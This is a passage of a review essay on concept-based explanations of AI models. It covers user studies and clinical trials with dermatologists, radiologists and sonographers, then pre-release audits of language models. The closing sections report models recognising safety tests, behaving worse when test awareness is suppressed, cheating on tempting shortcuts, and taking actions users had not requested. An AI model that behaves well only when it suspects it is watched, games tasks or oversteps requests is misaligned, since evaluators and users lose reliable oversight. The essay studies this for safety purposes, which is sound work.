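| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing | 31.9 |

Participants clearly noticed when the snippets ignored the tracks. But they rated generalising concepts about the same as ones that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected them to value generalising concepts as highly as precise ones, since a model that recognises danger whatever the person is doing should cope better with new situations. When participants mentioned variety among the snippets in explaining their ratings, they nearly always described it as a fault.

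People's ratings of the AI depended at least as much on whether they agreed with its verdict as on the reasons it gave. On average, they rated it 44.3 when they agreed that a scene was dangerous but the AI's concept was only clothing, and 40.7 when they disagreed with that verdict but the concept matched the scene precisely.

It is debatable whether an AI should ignore a person's actions, because actions can affect danger. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) therefore varied the background, which is irrelevant. If all five example images share the background of the original photograph, the AI has probably used it and may fail when the background differs. The instructions warned the 59 participants that too much similarity could indicate this problem.

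Participants gave higher ratings when the examples kept the person's distance from the tracks the same (60.1, against 48.5 when it varied), and the same was true of the person's direction and action. Ratings were 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Forty people showed no clear preference about the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same and five preferred it to vary. When the examples got the distance wrong, participants on average preferred a matching background, so they gave the AI higher ratings for relying on the background instead of the feature that mattered most.

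These results look worse than those of Achtibat and colleagues, whose participants usually recognised that a classifier relied on a black border. But those participants knew which flaw to look for, and a border is easier to isolate than a repeated background. The question in the railway studies was also vague. Someone who noticed the repeated background might still think the AI had done well because its verdict was right. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged which features matter for danger instead of what the AI had relied on. If so, a doctor might approve of a list of sensible concepts without asking what else the model used.

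### Showing a track record

An alternative is to tell people where the model tends to be right, without giving reasons. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people judge from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more and learned the correct answer after each one. The model was right on 32 of the 40.

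| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Model's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, and the model's overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Answer, and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

To find similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the model would make mistakes. The tree sorted cases into groups, and participants saw how often the model had been right in the relevant group. Only the last two kinds of help led to significantly better decisions than no help. The gains were small, given that anyone who always followed the model would have scored 80%. Participants who saw the record on similar people along with the answer scored 2.5 points higher than with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

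The record's effect depended on the number it showed. When the model was wrong, participants who saw a poor record on similar people had 45% lower odds of following it than the group that saw only the answer, while those who saw a good record had 88% higher odds. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which presents the study to physicians, nevertheless describes the record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. People who saw the record followed such answers somewhat less than people who saw the model's confidence, but the difference was not significant.

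Participants with the record did not report understanding the model better than other participants did. *Beyond Confidence Scores* takes this as a sign that people learn when to rely on a model through exposure rather than explanation. However, every group with a model saw the same number of cases and got the same feedback, so exposure alone can't account for the differences between them. The study also had no group with concept explanations. It does show that people can make slightly better decisions without feeling they understand a model better, which is a reason not to judge explanations by reported understanding.

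### From card players to doctors

Blackjack is in one respect an easier test of concept correction than dermatology. Anyone can see whether a card is a seven, and a known rule gives the best move, whereas clinicians often disagree about whether a sign is present. If sliders do little to help card players, they may also do little to help clinicians, but a benefit in Blackjack might not carry over to disputed signs.

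Experts may also respond differently from lay people to the same explanation. Furby and colleagues suspect that their dermatology participants treated the model as a second opinion, while lay players followed it when unsure. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in task, model and accuracy. Müller notes that train drivers judging danger routinely consider people's actions and state of mind, which the lay participants gave little weight. A concept that a novice finds irrelevant could therefore be important to a professional.

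A study by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* found that explainable AI for skin diagnosis affected clinicians and lay people differently, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Digital Health Insights gives figures for lay people that appear to come from the same study. Explanations written by a language model improved their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI's diagnosis was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with these explanations and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone.

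## Clinical studies with doctors

Unlike Furby and colleagues' 12-person dermatology study, two larger melanoma trials compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an explanation in dermatologists' terms.

### A melanoma trial in three phases

Chanda and colleagues tested their melanoma system on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each clinician diagnosed 14 moles, half of them melanomas, in three phases at least two weeks apart. In the first phase they had no help, and in the second they saw the system's diagnosis. In the third, they also saw which features the system had detected, where it had found them, and whether the evidence for them was strong or weak. The researchers didn't tell the clinicians that the moles were the same each time.

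| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis, from 1 to 10 | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis, from 1 to 10 | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas diagnosed correctly and the share of harmless moles diagnosed correctly. The last two rows combine averages that the paper gives separately for cases where the system was certain and cases where it wasn't.

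Clinicians' accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points when they saw the system's diagnosis. It rose by another 0.9 points when they also saw the explanation, but this second increase could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than before, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Even with both the diagnosis and the explanation, clinicians were less accurate on average than the system alone, which scored 81%.

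The paper's title says that the explanations increased confidence and trust, and the paper reports increases of 12% and 18%. But on the ten-point scales, the averages rose by only about 0.3 and 0.2 points, or 3 to 4%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the average rating stays at 3, but the percentage changes of +100% and −50% average +25%.

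We can also estimate how often clinicians followed right and wrong advice. If the system was right on 81% of the images and R is the share of right diagnoses that they followed, then without explanations

0.81 × R + 0.19 × 0.63 = 0.771

so R is about 80%. The same calculation gives about 82% with explanations. Clinicians therefore followed slightly more of the right diagnoses and slightly more of the wrong ones. The increase for wrong diagnoses could be chance (p = 0.126), but there is no sign that explanations helped clinicians tell the two apart.

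Clinicians trusted the system's diagnosis much more when they agreed with it (7.6 on average) than when they disagreed (4.8). Their trust was almost the same whether the explanation offered strong evidence (6.95) or weak evidence (6.96), although weak evidence should have made them more careful.

For melanomas, clinicians' trust was also somewhat higher when the system named the same features they had chosen in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). For harmless moles, the correlation was slightly negative. The system often explained these diagnoses with the term "melanoma simulator", because one of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used it for most harmless moles. Many participants disagreed with the term, so one annotator's habit can make an explanation less convincing to other experts.

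Clinicians with more experience examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely examined moles this way had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone and lost the most when explanations were added. This would fit Jacovi and colleagues' claim that only people who know a field can judge a model's reasoning, but the second trial found no link with years of experience.

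### A small gain in the second trial

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and a more accurate system. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 moles with the system's diagnoses in view, then assessed the same moles at least two weeks later with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and did not change for 22.

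Each dermatologist assessed 16 moles, so a gain of 2.8 points is about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. If getting better and getting worse were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a gain is moderate. The gain was 3.2 points for the 51 dermatologists who took part online and 2.3 points for the 25 who took part on site, but the on-site gain was not statistically significant.

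The researchers suggest several reasons why accuracy rose in this trial but not clearly in the first. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. The system was better, and it showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier one had also shown weak evidence. All of these reasons are plausible, but neither trial tested them separately.

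The two systems also differ in how faithful their explanations are. The first system based its diagnosis on the features it detected, but it had learned only from images with expert annotations and did not generalise well. To train on more images, the researchers gave the new system two outputs, one for the features and one for the diagnosis. Both outputs use the same internal representation, but the diagnosis no longer depends on the predicted features. If the system reports "grey patterns" and diagnoses melanoma, the dermatologist knows that it detected those patterns, but they may not be why it made the diagnosis.

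The explanation could still help, because a doctor who had overlooked the grey patterns can now look at them. But then the gain in accuracy is evidence that pointing out relevant features helps doctors, not that understanding the model does. An unexplained diagnosis with a separate feature detector might have worked just as well.

The trial also tracked where the dermatologists looked. Their eyes settled on more points when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed (19.6 versus 14.2 with the diagnosis alone, and 22.7 versus 16.7 with explanations). So they seem to have examined the cases they disagreed on more closely instead of simply dismissing the system. Eye movements can't show whether the dermatologists were checking the explanation or looking for reasons to reject it.

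### What the order of the phases leaves open

In both trials, every doctor saw the explanations last. Any change in accuracy therefore combines the effect of the explanations with the effects of practice, a second look at the same mole, and how much care the doctors took that day. Chanda and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. That makes it less likely that memory of individual moles affected accuracy, but it doesn't rule out an effect of practice with the task or the system.

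A crossover design would separate these effects by showing half of the doctors the explanations in the first round and the other half in the second. Let P be the gain from doing the task a second time and E the gain from explanations. Doctors who get explanations in the second round improve by P + E, and doctors who get them in the first round improve by P − E. If these improvements were 2.8 and 1.0 points, E would be half the difference, or 0.9, and P would be 1.9. This assumes that doctors who start with explanations don't carry what they learned from them into the second round.

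The fixed order could also have hidden a benefit. If clinicians had lost interest by the third phase of the first trial, explanations might have helped them by more than the 0.9 points measured. We can conclude only that the dermatologists in the second trial did better in the round with explanations than in the round without them. Neither trial isolates the effect of naming concepts, because the explanations combined words with outlined areas.

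### Confidence in wrong answers

Most of the diagnoses in these trials were right, so the trials provide little evidence about overreliance. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) deliberately made half of the advice wrong. Their model rates lung nodules on CT scans from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant). It bases the rating on properties that radiologists use, such as how round a nodule is and how sharp its margin is. For each property, it also finds a prototype, a nodule from the training data that looks similar in that respect.

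Six radiologists judged 36 nodules. For 12 of them, they saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another 12, they also saw scores for the properties, and for the last 12, they saw the scores and the prototypes. When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate the more explanation they had. When it was wrong, the property scores made little difference to their accuracy, but it fell when they also saw the prototypes.

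The radiologists' confidence in the model when it was right was about the same with or without explanations, but their confidence when it was wrong tended to rise as the explanations became fuller. Explanations that supported warranted trust would have raised confidence in the model when it was right relative to when it was wrong. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), which introduced the model, had suggested that visible differences between a nodule and its prototypes would raise suspicion, but any suspicion they raised in this study was not enough to protect the radiologists from the model's mistakes.

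The study is too small to show how large this effect is. Each condition had only six wrong predictions and used different nodules, so some of the differences may come from how hard the nodules were. The radiologists also had to judge from a single flat image, without the full scan or any information about the patient, which may have made them more willing to defer. Five of the six radiologists said that the property scores had helped them assess malignancy, even though the explanations may have misled them.

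Other studies of clinicians have had similar results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. In one of the ten, Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 doctors and pharmacists recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions. The participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify the incorrect ones. A possible reason, from earlier interviews by the same team, is that some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, and others consulted them only to confirm what they already thought.

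*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' overreliance on incorrect AI suggestions. The experimenters designed these explanations by hand, so the result can't be due to poor explanation technology.

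Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from incorrect advice. Two reported positive results, two reported negative results, one reported mixed results and one found no effect. The mixed results came from Gallée and colleagues, whose study was the only one of the six to use named properties. Almost no research has therefore directly tested whether concept explanations help doctors reject wrong advice.

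Both positive results came from Cabitza and colleagues, whose designs did more than give reasons for the AI's answer. One showed doctors similar past cases and raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. These designs may work because they make doctors compare alternatives. The studies had only 16 and 10 participants, but presenting evidence on both sides would be easy to do with concepts. For example, a system could list the features that count against melanoma as prominently as those that count for it.

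### Heatmaps and concepts compared

Prostate MRI is one of the few areas where researchers have tried both heatmaps and concept explanations. Ud Din and colleagues describe two studies by Gulum and colleagues, each with ten radiologists. In one, heatmaps didn't improve the detection of lesions. In the other, the radiologists found heatmaps hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because the heatmaps often marked the wrong place. Hamm and colleagues (2023) instead gave seven radiologists interactive concept explanations, and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scores on PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale for how likely a lesion is to be a significant cancer.

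The review cites this contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The type may well matter, but the studies also differed in design, and the radiologists' main complaint about the heatmaps was inaccuracy. They would probably have disliked inaccurate concepts too. A fair comparison would give the same doctors both kinds of explanation for the same model.

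*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) compared only doctors' opinions of different explanations. Five experienced gastroenterologists saw several explanations of a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. These included ordinary heatmaps, separate heatmaps for each concept from concept relevance propagation, and TCAV scores.

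| Doctor | Ordinary heatmaps | Concept heatmaps | TCAV scores | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Negative | Positive | Ordinary heatmaps |
| 2 | Positive | Negative | Positive | Concepts with typical example images |
| 3 | Mixed | Positive | Negative | Either kind of heatmap, depending on the purpose |
| 4 | Negative | Negative | Negative | None |
| 5 | Positive | Positive | Positive | All three together |

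Ud Din and colleagues cite this study as showing that gastroenterologists preferred concept explanations to heatmaps, but the doctors were divided. Several thought the concept heatmaps contained too much information to use during a procedure. The third doctor preferred ordinary heatmaps for finding an abnormality and concept heatmaps for working out what kind it was. That seems sensible, because a doctor who has just overlooked a polyp first needs to know where it is.

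The study was also a weak test of what concepts can add. Its concept heatmaps and TCAV scores covered only two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument". Every abnormal image in the test set for the TCAV scores contained a polyp, so the concept "polyp" added little to the prediction that an image was abnormal. Concepts that describe a polyp's surface would give a doctor more information, and Storås and colleagues suggest trying them.

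The explanations were more useful for finding faults in the network. One method grouped similar predictions and showed that the network used a green inset, which displays the position of the endoscope, to recognise some normal images. A doctor can do little about this during an examination, but a developer can remove the inset from the training images. Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods don't yet meet the requirements for clinical use but can help researchers and developers. One doctor pointed out that an explanation could reduce trust in a correct answer if it showed that the network had used something the doctor did not expect.

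### Two studies of fetal ultrasound

Bashir and colleagues (2025) ran the largest hospital study of concept explanations in the review, working with 46 clinicians and six hospitals. They used a concept bottleneck model for fetal growth scans. Its explanations covered anatomical landmarks and image quality, and it outlined structures in the scan. According to Ud Din and colleagues, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases and the outlines in 72.4%.

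These explanations have a practical advantage over a list of reasons for a diagnosis. If an explanation shows that a landmark is missing, the operator can move the probe and take another image. But the review lists the study under clinicians' understanding of the explanations and how useful they found them, not under decisions. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the explanations led to better images or more accurate measurements of the fetus.

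*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) did measure performance, but on a different ultrasound task and with a different type of explanation. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from 65 images of its head, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation consisted of heatmaps and similar-looking parts of training images, with no named concepts. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. It was 14.3 days with explanations, but this further decrease was not statistically significant.

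Individual results varied widely around that average. With explanations, six clinicians' errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors rose, by up to 4.6 days. The clinician who improved most agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another, who said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Neither experience nor prior opinions about AI predicted who would benefit.

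With so few participants, the study could have missed a real gain. Based on the ten individual changes, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so the explanations may have helped quite a lot or done slight harm. Here too, everyone saw the explanations last.

Nicolson and colleagues also propose a way to measure reliance when answers are numbers rather than right or wrong. A clinician relies on the model if their new estimate is closer to the model's than their first one was. This reliance is appropriate if the model's estimate was more accurate than the clinician's first. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old and a sonographer first estimates 27. If the model estimates 29 and the sonographer changes to 28, the reliance is appropriate. Changing to 26 after the model estimates 25 would be overreliance.

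By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of the images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as overreliance, which is the more usual worry. Under-reliance made the sonographers' estimates less accurate, since the model's average error was only 9.4 days. The task was unusual, though, because sonographers normally work out fetal age by measuring structures and have no training in judging it by eye.

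The same pattern appears in three studies that tested doctors without AI, with the AI's answer, and with both the answer and an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues report the brain tumour figures, which come from a study of 35 neurosurgeons by Jin and colleagues.

| Task | No AI | AI's answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain tumours, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
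| Fetal age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Most of the doctors' improvement came from seeing the AI's answer, and the explanation did not add a statistically significant amount in any of the three studies. Only the melanoma study used named concepts, while the other two used visual explanations.

*Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening* reports that a chart based on a network's internal representation helped examiners detect heart defects. The AUC rose from 0.966 to 0.975 for experts and from 0.616 to 0.748 for residents. The residents improved substantially, but the study compared AI with explanations to no AI at all, so the gains combine the value of the AI's findings with the value of presenting them in a form that people can interpret.

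### Small studies and favourable counts

Evaluations with clinicians are still uncommon. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, only 17 of 387 studies in that field evaluated their explanations rather than only presenting them. Ud Din and colleagues searched the literature across medical imaging up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used heatmaps or similar methods and six used concepts. The median study had ten participants. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, partly because they automatically gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

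Among studies that measured each outcome explicitly, the results look favourable until we come to safety:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

These counts give a tiny study the same weight as a large one. The count for decisions also seems to overstate the benefit of explanations. The reviewers cite the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, but 5.2 of those 6 points came from seeing the AI's answer. They later say that the explanations added no significant improvement. In the same study, 31% of the decisions that doctors changed because of an explanation were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect.

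The reviewers conclude that explanations based on examples or concepts look more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence for example-based explanations is an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, although the review was supposed to cover only health professionals. Their evidence for concept-based explanations consists mainly of the usefulness ratings from Bashir and colleagues, the divided opinions of five gastroenterologists, and Hamm and colleagues' study of seven radiologists. The review includes neither melanoma trial, though both are larger than nearly all the studies it covers. Adding them would strengthen the case that concept-based explanations can slightly improve accuracy, but not the case that they reduce overreliance.

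### From ratings to patients

About two fifths of the 51 studies only asked clinicians for their opinions or had a few experts inspect the explanations. Opinions can show whether an explanation is readable and fits into a doctor's work, but they are a less reliable measure of understanding. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood explanations. In the fetal age study, however, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates improved.

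Reading tests such as the melanoma trials can measure changes in diagnoses, but they use an artificial mix of cases. Half of the moles in each trial were melanomas, while most of the moles that dermatologists see are harmless. If an explanation helped doctors detect 5 percentage points more of the melanomas but made them misdiagnose 1 point more of the harmless moles, balanced accuracy would rise by 2 points. In a clinic where 20 of 1,000 moles are melanomas, the doctors would find one more melanoma and wrongly suspect about ten more harmless moles. That may be a good trade-off, but a hospital couldn't see it from balanced accuracy alone.

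Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions with heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not change their diagnoses. In another, explanations accompanied a significant improvement in grading narrowed neck arteries at three centres. Of the four, only the study by Bashir and colleagues used concept explanations, and its main result for clinicians was a usefulness rating.

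The reviewers found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to ignore a model, stopped reading its explanations, or lost some of their own skill. Studies of patient outcomes are also missing. For melanoma, such a study would follow patients to see whether explanations reduce missed cancers or unnecessary operations.

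## Case reports from language model developers and banks

Language model developers now search a model's activations for concepts before releasing it. Researchers at the British bank Barclays have proposed similar checks for models used in finance. An auditor then uses these concepts to decide whether the model is fit to use at all. Some of the concepts are specific to a field, such as market sentiment in finance, but developers mostly look for concepts related to the model's conduct, such as deception or awareness of being tested.

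An auditor has less to check these concepts against than a doctor does. A dermatologist who reads "blue-whitish veil" can look at the mole, but "awareness of being tested" describes the model itself, so the auditor can only change the activations or the input and see whether the model's behavior fits the concept's name. A single decision to release a model also affects millions of later conversations, so even rare misconduct matters.

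### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers publish test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release.

Many safety tests put a model in an invented scenario that tempts it to do something harmful. For example, the model might find emails showing that it could delete evidence of its own misconduct unnoticed. In one set of 100 such scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful actions, but over 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it suspected a test, the result would be a poor guide to its behavior in real use. Anthropic could have discarded the runs in which the model mentioned a test, but this works only if the model mentions its suspicion whenever it has one.

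The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the model's middle layer. They compared an early version of the model with the final one and looked for features that had become more active on the test scenarios. Features they named "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were near the top of the list. For the 100 scenarios, they measured activations only while the model was reading the prompt, so its own remarks about tests can't explain the increase.

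A second method needed no named features. Before each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between two versions of the model:

amplified score = final + α(final − earlier)

With α = 1, a word that scored 2 in the earlier version and 3 in the final one gets a score of 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and sooner. In one scenario it mentioned a test when the final model had not, which suggests that the final model was already close to mentioning one.

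To find out whether these concepts affected behaviour, Anthropic pushed the activations in the opposite direction while the model worked. The researchers tried 14 directions, of which ten were autoencoder features and four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

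| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unaltered | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, altered | Harmful actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied temptations | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9%, mostly 0–5% | about 11% |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

On the 100 varied scenarios, all 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test. As a control, the researchers also suppressed ten random features with the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced the mentions less and caused no harmful actions.

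The largest effect is probably real. If an alteration made no difference, a split as uneven as 8 harmful actions to 0 on the same 100 scenarios would occur less than 1% of the time, although the chance of seeing one such split among 14 directions is higher. A split of 3 to 0 would occur about a quarter of the time, so the evidence for many of the other directions is weak. The random features are a fair control only for the ten autoencoder features, because Anthropic did not adjust the four directions from prompt pairs to the same strength.

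### Other explanations for the effect

A direction may combine two concepts, just as a "veil" vector may partly be a melanoma vector. If one of Anthropic's directions contained both test awareness and ethical behaviour, suppressing it would cause harm simply because it also suppressed ethical behaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the examples that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. The alteration may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one run, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual for this model.

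The "fake or suspicious content" feature may also help the model recognise fraud in real use, since its name covers suspicious content and it makes words such as "fraud" more likely. Suppressing it might then make the model easier to misuse whether or not the model represents the situation as a test. Anthropic repeated the experiment on a later model and found that suppressing test awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic wrote that considering whether a request is a test may simply be part of how the model recognises misuse, and would then also protect it outside tests. Mowshowitz comments that this shouldn't be hard to check.

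Altering a direction can show that it can change a model's behaviour, but not how much it affects behaviour when the model is left unaltered. To test this, Anthropic collected ten responses from the early version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of the four main features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance. These features therefore explain a small part of the model's good behaviour in the tests.

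Anthropic concluded that test awareness accounted for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Even with test awareness suppressed, the final model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The comparison put Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because the older models were unaltered. But a model can be no worse than those already in use and still be unsafe. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4.5 "very likely" to be among the most trustworthy systems yet released, but called the science of such assessments "extremely nascent".

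### From features to sentences

Anthropic has since changed its tools. By June 2026, it had reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, described an audit using a natural language autoencoder. This tool uses ordinary sentences to describe the activations at one point in a text, so nobody has to name thousands of features first.

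An AI investigator based on Claude used the tool to search for places where the model's internal representations differed from its written output. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In some cases, the model left out a caveat that its activations marked as important. In others, it took a significant action the user hadn't requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved it. During a simulated emotional support conversation, the readouts described a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned one.

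Anthropic did not consider any of these findings a sign of significant misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of the readouts.

The audit can't show how common these internal states are, because the investigator examined conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. A sentence describing an activation can also be wrong, and it is harder to check than a feature's name. Bouzid and colleagues could test a name by using it to predict which new examples would activate the feature, but a sentence such as "the user has approved this" describes one moment in one conversation.

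### The November 2026 assessment

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards. The assessment before this release measured test awareness in an automated audit. An AI investigator read the activations behind each conversation, and an AI judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

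*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that 43% of conversations scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations when it represents them as tests and in 10% when it doesn't. If 43% of the audit conversations are of the first kind, the audit finds misbehaviour in

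0.43 × 2% + 0.57 × 10% = 6.6%

of them. In real use, where the model might never represent the conversation as a test, the rate would be 10%. If the two rates were equal, the audit would be accurate however often the model recognised a test. So the 43% alone can't tell an auditor how far to correct the result. The judge's score doesn't fill the gap, because the judge infers the connection to a choice from the readouts. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment tested that connection by changing the activations.

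*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that changed the input instead. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This suggests that test awareness now has a large effect in at least one setting. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from detecting one unprompted.

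The concern about test awareness did not prevent the release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the rating for misalignment risk stayed at "low", and tentatively agrees with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The alignment assessment supports one of these arguments, and the others concern experience with earlier models and with the training process. One limitation Anthropic lists is that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

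### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

When auditors already know which concept they want to detect, a sparse autoencoder may be the wrong tool. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in messages to a language model. A simple probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of messages that were not in its training data. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

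The result makes sense because a probe learns from examples of the concept itself, here "harmful intent", while an autoencoder may not have a small set of features that matches it.

Later work has mostly used the two tools for different tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 fits this view well. The researchers found "fake or suspicious content" through the autoencoder without having to specify it in advance. Once they knew what to look for, the direction from just two sentences, one "fictional" and one "real", was among the most effective at changing the model's behaviour in longer conversations.

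In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. They developed designs that handled long texts better, and their findings informed the probes that Google uses to detect misuse of its Gemini models. For this purpose, a concept only has to be readable from the model's internal representations, because a probe can usefully flag dangerous requests even if the model itself never uses that information.

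### Concept bottlenecks for text

Developers can also build named concepts into a language model. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) did this first for text classification. Their method gets its concepts from a language model, as does the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues for images. One concept for positive restaurant reviews, for example, is "good service". A text-similarity model then scores how well each concept fits each training text. On four standard tasks, including judging reviews and sorting news by topic, the method's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary model's.

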